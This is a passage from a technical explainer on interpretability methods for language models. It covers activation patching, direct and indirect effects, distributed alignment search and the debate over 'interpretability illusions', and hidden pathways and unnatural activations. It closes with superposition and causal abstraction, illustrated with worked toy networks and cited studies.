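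Sometimes the choice of frozen values makes no difference. The final activation is a sum, so if a researcher also fixes the last rescaling step, the frozen values cancel, and a component's direct effect on the logits is the change in its output multiplied by a constant matrix. In the invented network, the first layer's direct effect is 2 no matter what value we freeze the second layer at. The main advantage of freezing everything is that direct effects on the logits add up across components and no later layer can compensate.

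For a path that ends at another component, the effect again depends on the values at which we hold that component's other inputs. We got an effect of 8 through the second layer by keeping its other input at the clean value, $x = 1$. If we hold that input at 0 instead, corrupting $f_0$ changes the second layer's output from $2^2 = 4$ to 0, an effect of 4. Most heads and MLPs respond nonlinearly to their input, so researchers who study paths between them should state the values they held fixed.

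*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures a component's direct effect by swapping its output just before the last rescaling step, then subtracts this from the total effect to get the indirect effect. The subtraction is sound because the later layers keep the values they had before the patch. The difference is the total indirect effect (TIE) through those layers, which includes any interaction between them and the patched component. Subtracting a controlled direct effect instead can mislead, as the epidemiologists' mistakes showed.

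### What freezing hides

A component's direct effect on the logits excludes any effect it has through other components. In Chinchilla, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. GPT-2's S-inhibition heads affect the output mainly by changing where the name-mover heads attend, so most of their influence disappears when the name movers are frozen. A researcher who ranked heads by direct effect would find those at the end of the circuit but miss the earlier heads that act through them.

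Direct effects can also overstate a component's importance. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network in which a later part always subtracts exactly what an earlier part added. The earlier part has a direct effect, but editing it never changes the output. Late MLPs in Chinchilla similarly cancel some of what earlier parts added, but only partially.

The most serious limitation for probes is that a component at one token can't have a direct effect on a prediction made at another, because only attention moves information between tokens. If a probe decodes grammatical number at a noun and the model chooses the verb several words later, freezing all later components guarantees a direct effect of zero, however much the model relies on the noun. The researcher has to leave the attention heads that carry the number unfrozen, which may also leave unfrozen some of the heads that compensate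 for the edit.

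## Can a learned direction be patched as if it were a variable?

When a concept lies along a direction that combines hundreds of units, patching one unit slightly changes both the concept and everything else that unit helps encode. Patching along a probe's direction may have no effect on the output, as in the birth-year experiment. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead searches for a direction along which patching changes the output in the intended way. But because DAS selects directions for their effect, we should expect a large effect even if the network doesn't normally use the direction.

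### How DAS learns what to patch

Let $P$ be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length one. To patch the subspace they span, a researcher replaces the base run's activation $h_b$ by

$$h' = h_b + P P^\top (h_s - h_b),$$

where $h_s$ is the activation from the source run. Multiplying by $P^\top$ gives the difference between the two runs in the subspace's own coordinates, and multiplying by $P$ turns it back into a change to the activation. With one column, this is the one-direction patch from the first section. With as many columns as dimensions, it is whole-state patching.

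Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS as a way to learn $P$:

1. Write a simple program that solves the task and has a named intermediate variable.
2. Pick a base and a source input, and calculate what the program would answer on the base input if the variable had its source value.
3. Run the network on the base input with the subspace patched from the source run.
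4. Adjust $P$ by gradient descent to bring the network's output closer to the program's answer, leaving the network's own weights fixed.
5. Repeat for many pairs.

The researcher chooses the number of columns, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this too.

A small network from the same paper shows what the method can find. It takes two inputs $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden units are

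$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q,$$

and it answers "true" if they add up to more than 1.8. Let the base input be (0, 1) and the source input (1, 1). Changing $p$ to its source value should make the answer "true". Copying $h_1$ from the source run gives a sum of only 1.54, and copying $h_2$ gives 0.94, so neither patch works. But the hidden units are just the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, swap the coordinate for $p$ and rotate forward again, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

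The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer that the program predicts. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to take two pairs of objects and answer yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Their program first checks each pair separately. DAS found subspaces for the two checks that scored 100% on the data used to fit them, while the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search scored 60%.

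Even a perfect score does not show which variable the subspace represents. In a BERT model trained to judge inferences, DAS found a subspace for whether one word implies another ("dog" implies "mammal"), again with 100% accuracy. When the researchers divided the subspace further, they found that it held the identities of the two words, from which later layers could compute the relation. They also ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not control small networks, but its accuracy rose as they made the hidden layer much larger than the input, because with enough dimensions the search can find useful directions in random weights.

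### Controlling the output through a silent unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a three-unit network in which a patch succeeds for what looks like the wrong reason. From a single number $x$, the network computes

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad Y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

The unit $h_1$ contains the input but does not affect the output, so they call it disconnected. The unit $h_2$ would affect the output, but it is zero for every input, so they call it dormant. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. The table shows what happens if we patch from a source run with $x = 5$ into a base run with $x = 1$.

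| Direction patched | Hidden units after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_1$ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_2$ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| $h_3$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone doesn't change the output, but patching the direction halfway between them changes it to 5, just as patching $h_3$ does. The two runs differ along this mixed direction because they differ in $h_1$. The patch moves the activation along the whole direction, so it also changes $h_2$, which changes the output even though $h_3$ keeps its base value. This happens for every pair of inputs, so the mixed direction has an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

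### A case in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, on the indirect-object task from the previous section. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 add a position signal (whether the repeated name came first or second) to the residual stream, and the name movers use it from layer 9 onwards. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads, but the original circuit study found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position signal in this MLP's hidden units and in the residual stream after layer 8, patching between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names.

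An MLP's hidden units affect the rest of the model only through its output matrix. Here the matrix maps 3,072 units to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are disconnected from the output. One can therefore test the learned direction by removing its disconnected part and patching along what remains. If the direction works like the mixed one above, most of the effect should disappear. In the residual stream no direction is strictly disconnected, so the researchers removed the part that does not affect the name movers' queries. The figures show the average fall in the logit difference. A fall above 100% means that the wrong name now has the higher logit on average.

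| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching one direction inside the MLP removed nearly half the logit difference, even though patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Most of the direction's effect depended on a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself. This part also separated the two kinds of sentence much better than the rest of the direction did, as expected if the rest is nearly dormant. The test used new names and sentence templates, so DAS had not simply memorised its training examples.

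Using a larger subspace didn't help. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP reduced the logit difference by 62%, but only by 17% when the researchers patched the disconnected and connected parts as separate directions. They also generated an MLP with random weights, ran DAS on its hidden units, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference more than patching the direction in the real MLP did, even though GPT-2 can't have been using the random MLP, which was never part of it.

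The researchers expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream, because the MLP's hidden units will correlate with the signal and its output matrix can write to the direction that carries the signal. They therefore recommend running DAS on the residual stream and checking the result by other means. The residual-stream direction they found passed several such checks. It was close to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive (a cosine of 0.78), and only the S-inhibition heads wrote different values to it for the two name orders.

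The MLP result might also mean that the layer contains two directions that both carry the signal but cancel each other, like the last two rows of the three-unit table, where one patch raises the output by 4 and the other lowers it by 4. Patching the whole layer would then leave the output unchanged, although both directions affect it. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely that strong signals cancel so exactly in layer after layer. The result with random weights is also evidence against this explanation.

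### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the inventors of DAS, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good description of a distributed concept will often include such directions. Removing them may damage a correct answer as well as a spurious one.

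They try the test on $h_3$, the unit that carries the input in the three-unit network. The output responds only to movement along $(0, 2, 1)$, and the component of $h_3$ in that direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with this component raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the full effect, so the test wrongly rejects $h_3$.

This figure depends on using a vector with length less than one. If we first scale the vector to length one, as in an ordinary patch, it gives the full effect, contrary to the claim in a footnote of the reply that rescaling would make matters worse. But the mixed direction then also gives the full effect, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and removing the disconnected part of any other direction leaves that one. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than $h_3$ does. Either way, the test can't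 identify $h_3$, so the objection holds for this network. The objection is weaker for GPT-2, where 768 dimensions remain after the removal. The original code did rescale, so a shorter vector doesn't explain the drop from 46.7% to 13.5%.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the size of the GPT-2 effect. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They note that a patch can halve the logit difference by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that editing one component won't usually flip a signal written by four heads, so a 46.7% shift is large for a single direction. That seems right, and accuracy can miss real contributions. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on each attention head of layer 8 separately, every head scored 0%, but the layer's combined attention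 output scored about 48%.

Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also learned directions that made GPT-2 XL give the wrong city for a landmark, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one fixed answer, so the test doesn't show that it would work for other landmarks. In a conference version of the paper, which added DAS inventor Atticus Geiger as a co-author, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset.

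The two groups agree on most of the facts. In the reply's own experiments, DAS scored 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and its authors also conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. They would treat a well-supported case of a dormant route as a discovery about what the network could do. That is reasonable if the question is whether an edit can control the output, but a unit that stays at zero in an unedited run doesn't help explain that run's output.

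### When a part has more effect than the whole

In the GPT-2 table, both learned directions had larger effects than the whole activation that contains them. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the two runs and $g$ the gradient of the output. For small changes, patching a part $v$ of the difference changes the output by $g \cdot v$. If we split $\Delta$ into perpendicular parts, then

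$$g \cdot \Delta = g \cdot v_1 + g \cdot v_2 + \dots$$

so the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can exceed the whole only if the other parts add up to a negative number, that is, if they push the output back. In the three-unit network, which is linear, the sum is exact: the two mixed directions contribute $+4$ and $-4$, $h_3$ contributes $+4$, and whole-state patching gives 4.

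For one direction $u$, the effect is

$$(g \cdot u)(u \cdot \Delta).$$

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to $u$, and the second is how far the change of input moves the activation along it. The product is largest when $u$ lies halfway between $g$ and $\Delta$. If the angle between these two is $\theta$, and all pairs share the same gradient direction, the largest effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

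times the effect of the whole. At 60 degrees this is 1.5. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle just before the output was 79.7 degrees, at which a single direction can have about 3.3 times the effect of the entire activation.

A training objective that keeps rewarding a larger effect will move towards this maximum. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling until the probability of the source answer reaches 1. The network is rarely that certain even when it runs on the source input, so training continues to reward effects larger than any the network produces on its own.

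### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last layer's activation at the last token, just before the model calculates its logits. Patching the whole state there has exactly the same effect as replacing the input (the total effect), because nothing else reaches the output. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS from the same initial directions to match the total effect, its effect was typically within 3.0% of that target.

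DAS still exceeded the total effect when tested on factual prompts from the RAVEL benchmark that it had not seen in training. It did so in 223 of the 224 cases where it was possible for any single direction to exceed it.

Whole-state patching is a fair reference only if nothing else in the source input pushes the output the other way. In some grammar tasks, the paired subjects differed in both number and noun, such as "minister" and "senators". The researchers built new pairs that differed only in number, and the excess was about the same. An opposing effect from the noun therefore probably doesn't explain the excess, at least for these tasks.

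Whole-state patching at one position in the middle of a network leaves the other positions unchanged, so it usually produces only part of the total effect. The researchers patched six small models at one part of a sentence and one layer at a time. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change of input could reach. In one movie review, patching the whole activation at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced 9% of the total effect, while patching the DAS direction produced 86%. The DAS effect fell to 9% when the researchers held all later attention patterns fixed, which showed that the learned direction had worked mainly by making the last word attend more to the verb.

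The total effect was the wrong training target at these sites. A direction trained to match it still exceeded the effect of whole-state patching, by a median of 9% of the total effect (11% with cross-entropy), while a direction trained to match the effect of whole-state patching at its own site came close to that effect. Directions can also exceed whole-state patching without any training. The average gradient and the difference between class averages each had roughly the same summed effect as whole-state patching, but the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times as much.

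These results change how to interpret the ranking from CausalGym, a benchmark that compares methods for finding concepts on 29 grammar tasks. DAS has the largest effects, with a median score 2.1 to 3.1 times that of whole-state patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code had swapped the base and source word positions, which mattered in 19 of the tasks. After they corrected this, mean differences and probes rose to about the level of whole-state patching, while DAS stayed above it on all 19. DAS wasn't choosing better parts of the sentence, since whole-state patching did about as well at the places where DAS did best as at its own best places. The ranking therefore favors methods trained to produce large effects, and doesn't show that DAS locates concepts more accurately.

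Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence, whichever gives more.
2. Divide the learned effect by this number. If the ratio is clearly above one, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
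3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses the site.

They also suggest repeating the patch with attention frozen. The check needs at most five patched runs per pair, and it would have flagged the MLP direction in GPT-2. A failed check doesn't prove that the site is unused, since two signals there could cancel each other out. The experiments covered only models without instruction tuning and, inside the network, patched only one direction at a time.

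### What a strong effect shows about use

Patching along a learned direction is an instance of design A. A large effect on new examples is evidence of editability, no matter how the researcher found the direction, but it isn't enough to show reliance. The three-unit network shows how many tests can fail to distinguish the two.

The mixed direction in that network has perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Patching it has the same effect as patching the whole state, so the three-step check shows no excess. Design B doesn't detect the problem either. If we run the network on $x = 5$ and hold the mixed coordinate at its value for $x = 1$, the hidden units become $(3, -2, 5)$ and the output is 1. This removes the input's whole effect, as if that effect had depended on this coordinate.

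The evidence against the direction is that $h_2$ is never 2 or −2 in an ordinary run. Even this evidence depends on treating the three units as the natural parts of the network. Makelov and colleagues show that if we rotate the hidden layer so that the mixed direction becomes a unit, that unit carries the input to the output. In the new coordinates, $h_3$ combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one, and the network's behaviour gives us no reason to prefer either description.

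A language model offers more evidence because its heads and MLPs are separate components with their own inputs and outputs. In GPT-2, the residual-stream direction has both upstream and downstream support. In unedited runs the S-inhibition heads write the position signal to it, and the name movers respond to it. Patching this direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), so exceeding the whole-state effect doesn't disqualify a direction. The MLP direction has only the downstream evidence. The name movers respond when a patch makes the MLP write to the position signal, but in unedited runs the MLP's output barely changes with the order of the names.

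## Which assumptions about interventions fail for distributed representations?

Measuring a controlled direct effect requires setting one variable to a chosen value, in one definite way, without disturbing the others. When a concept is spread over many units, the researcher sets a probe's coordinate instead of a whole activation, and it becomes much harder to defend the assumption that the intervention meets these requirements.

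### One edit for each value

In the two-coordinate network from earlier, the output is $2h_1$ and the best probe computes the readout $h_1 + 4h_2$. Suppose we want to raise this readout by 4. Here are four ways to do it:

| Edit | Change in $(h_1, h_2)$ | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Move $h_1$ only | (4, 0) | +8 |
| Move $h_2$ only | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Smallest edit, along the probe's direction | (0.24, 0.94) | +0.47 |
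| Along the mean difference | (0.8, 0.8) | +1.6 |

The probe gives the same score after all four edits. We could get any other output change with the same change in the readout. For example, lowering $h_1$ by 4 and raising $h_2$ by 2 also raises the readout by 4 but lowers the output by 8.

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) describes the same problem using total cholesterol. In its invented example, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it. People with high LDL and low HDL have the same "medium" total cholesterol as people with low LDL and high HDL, but their risk of heart disease is 0.8 rather than 0.1. The average risk in the population is 0.48, so setting everyone's total cholesterol to medium could raise or lower the risk, depending on the diet or drug used. A randomised trial of one drug would give a clear answer, but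 its data would not show that another drug might have the opposite effect.

Patching along a probe's direction has the same weakness. The method always uses the smallest edit, so the result is repeatable, but it isn't necessarily the effect of the concept.

The choice of edit doesn't matter if heart disease depends on the two kinds of cholesterol only through their total. The corresponding condition for a probe is easy to derive. Two edits that change the readout by the same amount differ by a vector perpendicular to the probe's weights $w$. They always have the same effect only if moving perpendicular to $w$ never changes the output, which means that

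$$f(h) = g(w \cdot h)$$

for some function $g$. A probe for one concept in a language model will hardly ever meet this condition, because the activation also carries other information that the next word depends on. The condition also has to hold separately for each outcome. In a second example from Spirtes and Scheines, total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease but not on another illness, which depends on HDL alone.

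The best reply is to define the intervention by the edit instead of the readout. "Replace $h$ by $h + (c' - c)u$" specifies one vector, and its controlled direct effect is well defined. To call the result an effect of the *concept*, the researcher then has to argue that the concept changes activations in roughly this way. Matched inputs help because they show how the network's own activations change when only the concept does. Spirtes and Scheines consider the full range of possible effects the most informative answer when nobody knows which manipulation took place. In the two-coordinate network that range is unbounded, so a researcher would have to consider only a few plausible edits, such as the last two in the table.

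### Holding the rest fixed

A space of activations with 4,096 dimensions can contain at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks do this by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. Each unit then helps to represent many concepts, and changing one concept slightly shifts the readouts of others. Geiger and colleagues trace the idea of neurons that serve several concepts to the 1980s. In the simplest case of such sharing, rotating the axes gives each concept its own coordinate. No rotation can do this under superposition, because there are more concepts than dimensions.

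For two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016. Directions for related concepts can be much closer. Suppose concepts $A$ and $B$ have the directions

$$a = (1, 0), \qquad b = (0.6, 0.8),$$

whose cosine is 0.6. Moving the activation by 1 along $a$ raises the readout of $A$ by 1 and the readout of $B$ by 0.6. If we want $B$'s readout to stay the same, we have to move the activation by $(1, -0.75)$ instead. Now let the network's output be $B$'s readout. The first edit changes the output by 0.6 and the second doesn't change it at all, although both raise $A$'s readout by the same amount.

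It isn't obvious which edit holds "the rest" fixed. The first leaves everything perpendicular to $a$ unchanged, as in design A. The second leaves the other concept's readout unchanged, which seems closer to what a researcher wants, but it can hide a real effect of concept $A$ on the output. Suppose earlier layers form the activation by adding some amount of $a$ and some amount of $b$. When $A$ appears in a real input and the amount of $b$ stays the same, the activation moves along $a$, and the output rises by 0.6. In this network, only the first edit reproduces that change.

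When a network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, the effect of one concept "with all other concepts held constant" may not exist, because there may be no edit that changes only that concept's readout. For example, if a two-dimensional activation space contains three concept directions, no two of which are parallel, then fixing the readouts of two concepts fixes the whole activation, so the third readout can't change. The same happens in any space once the directions held fixed span it.

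In practice, a researcher only has to hold fixed the concepts that affect the measured output. A network that uses superposition must also tolerate some interference. For example, a shift of 0.016 may have no effect on a later unit that responds only above a threshold. The different definitions of "the rest" should therefore often agree when concepts are nearly perpendicular and edits are of ordinary size. This argument fails for large edits, because steering at a strength of 40 turns a shift of 0.016 into one of 0.63. It also fails for closely related concepts, where the researcher should run both versions of the edit and report both effects.

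### Activations that no input produces

Patching one coordinate can break the positivity assumption, because the new value may never occur together with the rest of the activation.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such combinations are almost unavoidable. Suppose a network's activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The only shape without this problem is a box whose sides are parallel to the patched axes.

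They also tested three methods on language models: patching a mean difference, a version of DAS, and replacing activations with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions). Each method produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

An unnatural activation can be harmless. If later layers don't use a direction, moving the activation along it doesn't change the output. Later layers might also use only the sign of a coordinate, in which case all positive values have the same effect. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the researcher claims. An edit that leaves the final output unchanged can still mislead someone who wants to know what happens in an intermediate layer.

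The harmful cases involve what they call hidden pathways, which are inactive in ordinary runs but affect the output after an edit. In one of their examples, an activation of four numbers feeds three units:

$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The class A average minus the class B average is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding this difference to the class B activations should turn them into class A activations.

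| Activation | $(u_1, u_2, u_3)$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B1 + difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B2 + difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds for both B1 and B2, so counting successes would score them the same. But for B1 it works only through $u_3$, a unit that is zero for every natural activation. For B2 it works through $u_1$, as A1 does.

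Grant and colleagues suggest projecting an edited activation back among the natural ones as a safeguard. In this example, both edited activations project to $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the closest mixture of A1 and A2, which has a score of zero. The projection therefore blocks both edits, including the one that used a normal unit, so it can't be used to distinguish a hidden pathway from a mere departure from natural activations.

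A hidden pathway can also affect the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context value that favours it. After the edit to B1, the network answers A when this value is below 0.75 and C when it is higher. Without any edit, C can win only when the value is above 1.25. A researcher who tested only low context values would miss this effect.

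Grant and colleagues address this by adding a penalty when training DAS. For each patch, they average natural activations that already have the values the patch is supposed to produce, and penalise the distance between the edited activation and this average. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On an artificial task, a version of the penalty that replaced the usual training objective cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%. Directions learned this way also worked better on classes left out of training. But the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful departures from natural activations, and they acknowledge that they have no general way to tell the two apart.

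### Why distance is a poor warning sign

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance can identify the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, and made sure that none fired on any test prompt, so the models behaved as before. After each edit, they could switch the pathways off to see whether the new answer had depended on them. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" in one task and between "he" and "she" in the other.

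Among edits that produced the intended answer, distance to the nearest natural activation did not reliably identify those that had used a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, its AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, where chance is 0.5. If anything, edits that gave the right answer through the wrong mechanism were closer to natural activations than those that used the right one. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking edit can change the answer through a hidden pathway, while changing it through the right mechanism often requires a larger edit. Keeping edits small or close to natural activations therefore does not ensure that they work through the right mechanism.

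Their alternative repeats the edited run while forcing each later MLP neuron to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. If much of the model's preference for that answer disappears, the answer depended on unnatural activity. This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. First moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones helped in most cases, but not for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B. Unnatural combinations seem the more worrying case for concepts spread over many units, and detecting them remains an unsolved problem.

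DAS can also go badly wrong when the planted pathways are present. When the researchers trained it on the pronoun task with the easily detected pathways in place, 81–100% of its successful patches got most of their effect from those pathways. A penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5% in GPT-2 small, the only model in which they tested it.

These figures don't show how common hidden pathways are in ordinary models. In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful patches with standard methods depended strongly on out-of-range activity. The exception was a version of DAS barred from using the main directions of variation. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on verb agreement looked suspicious when the researchers barred only a few of those directions. A low rate is only partly reassuring. The same test detected 80–94% of wrong-mechanism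 successes through the easily detected planted pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron in range.

### A direction is part of the activation

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, use an account of causation from the philosophy of science in which $X$ is a direct cause of $Y$ if some intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ while every other variable stays fixed. If a causal graph has one node for the activation $h$ and another for its coordinate $c = u \cdot h$, the coordinate can never count as a direct cause, because $c$ is part of $h$ and nobody can change it while holding $h$ fixed. A graph that contains LDL, HDL and total cholesterol has the same problem, since the arrows into total cholesterol represent a definition rather than a causal effect.

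Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it changes something besides its target that could affect the outcome by itself. A trial that gives patients a drug dissolved in alcohol is fat-handed, since the alcohol might be responsible for the result. If we treated a whole as a separate variable from its parts, every intervention on a part would be fat-handed, because changing the part also changes the whole.

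Holding a whole activation fixed while changing one of its coordinates seems the wrong way to treat a part. Millière and Buckner describe mechanistic explanation as naming a system's parts, describing how they interact, and showing how their organisation produces the behaviour. A gear helps to explain how a clock's hands move, but nobody would ask what the gear does while the clock as a whole stays unchanged. Likewise, the sensible causal question about a network is how the coordinate affects the output, not how it affects the activation that contains it.

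The solution is to replace $h$ in the graph with two variables that don't overlap, $c$ and the remainder $r$, as designs A and B do. Geiger and colleagues compare this to the digits of a number, which we can set independently even though each is part of the number. For example, changing the tens digit of 347 to 9 gives 397 and leaves the other digits the same.

This answers the objection about parts and wholes, but the edit can still be fat-handed with respect to the units. Moving $c$ changes every unit that contributes to the probe's direction, and some of those units may affect the output through their own paths. In the three-unit network from the previous section, patching the mixed direction switched on a unit that is otherwise always zero. That edit is fat-handed if the units are the variables, but it changes only its target if we rotate the axes so that the mixed direction becomes a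 coordinate.

Whether an edit is fat-handed thus depends on the list of variables, and a researcher needs some reason to prefer one list. The architecture provides one in some places. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating the hidden units would change what the network computes. That is a reason to treat the units as real parts of the network, so the objection that an edit is fat-handed has some force there. The residual stream has no natural axes, so it provides no such reason to prefer units to directions.

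### More than one set of variables

Interpretability researchers usually call any meaningful information they can extract from activations a "feature". According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), this usage doesn't imply that underlying factors generated the data or that only one set of features is correct.

Geiger and colleagues accept this. In their theory of causal abstraction, a researcher may describe the network in new coordinates as long as the change is invertible. Since we can always convert back, the new description loses nothing and predicts the same behaviour. They count the new coordinates as legitimate variables if interventions on them have two properties:

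- Setting two different variables gives the same result in either order.
- Setting one variable twice has the same result as the second setting alone.

The overlapping concepts $A$ and $B$ show what the first property rules out. If we start from an activation of $(0, 0)$ and set each readout by moving along that concept's own direction, the result depends on the order. Setting $A$'s readout to 1 and then $B$'s to 0 gives $(0.64, -0.48)$, while the opposite order gives $(1, 0)$, so the two readouts are not separate variables under these edits. They become separate if we change each one while holding the other fixed, as the edit $(1, -0.75)$ did. But this works only while there are no more concepts than dimensions, because an invertible linear map can't produce extra coordinates. Superposition has more concepts than dimensions, so the theory's answer doesn't cover it when we want to treat all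 the concepts as separate coordinates at once.

Geiger and colleagues don't require maps to be linear because they worry that this would be too restrictive. They mention simple recurrent networks with "onion" representations that linear maps can't separate. But allowing every invertible map creates a different problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any network and any algorithm solve the same task, then under fairly mild conditions some invertible map makes the network look like a perfect implementation of the algorithm. The most important conditions are that, at every layer, different inputs have different activations and each possible output has some activation that produces it. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof supports the first condition at the last token for the current language models they studied.

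Roughly, a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table. Each input has its own activation, so the map can match each activation to the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input, and store that value in a coordinate. After the patch, the inverse map can produce an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, even if the network itself doesn't implement the algorithm.

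Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using DAS with an invertible neural network in place of a rotation. In one test, on the indirect-object task with a variable for the order of the names, patches produced the predicted answer 100% of the time in Pythia language models with random weights. The maps also aligned the algorithm with trained models too small to have learned the task, though less accurately. In another test, a small network compared two pairs of objects. With linear maps, the algorithm's variables seemed hard to control in the third layer, but with nonlinear maps this difference between layers disappeared. A conclusion about where a network represents something can thus depend on the choice of map.

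Every kind of map failed when the algorithm's variable was the identity of the first object, with accuracy staying at about 50%. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small. They also note that the theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. They describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. This caveat applies less to the experiments, where they scored the trained maps on examples held out from training.

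The reply from causal abstraction is correct that an invertible change of coordinates gives legitimate variables, in the sense that the new description is accurate and we can intervene on it. This answers the complaint that a direction isn't a "real" unit, but it doesn't show that the network, rather than the map, does the computation that the new variables describe. Requiring the map to be linear reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, as the success of ordinary DAS on wide untrained networks showed.

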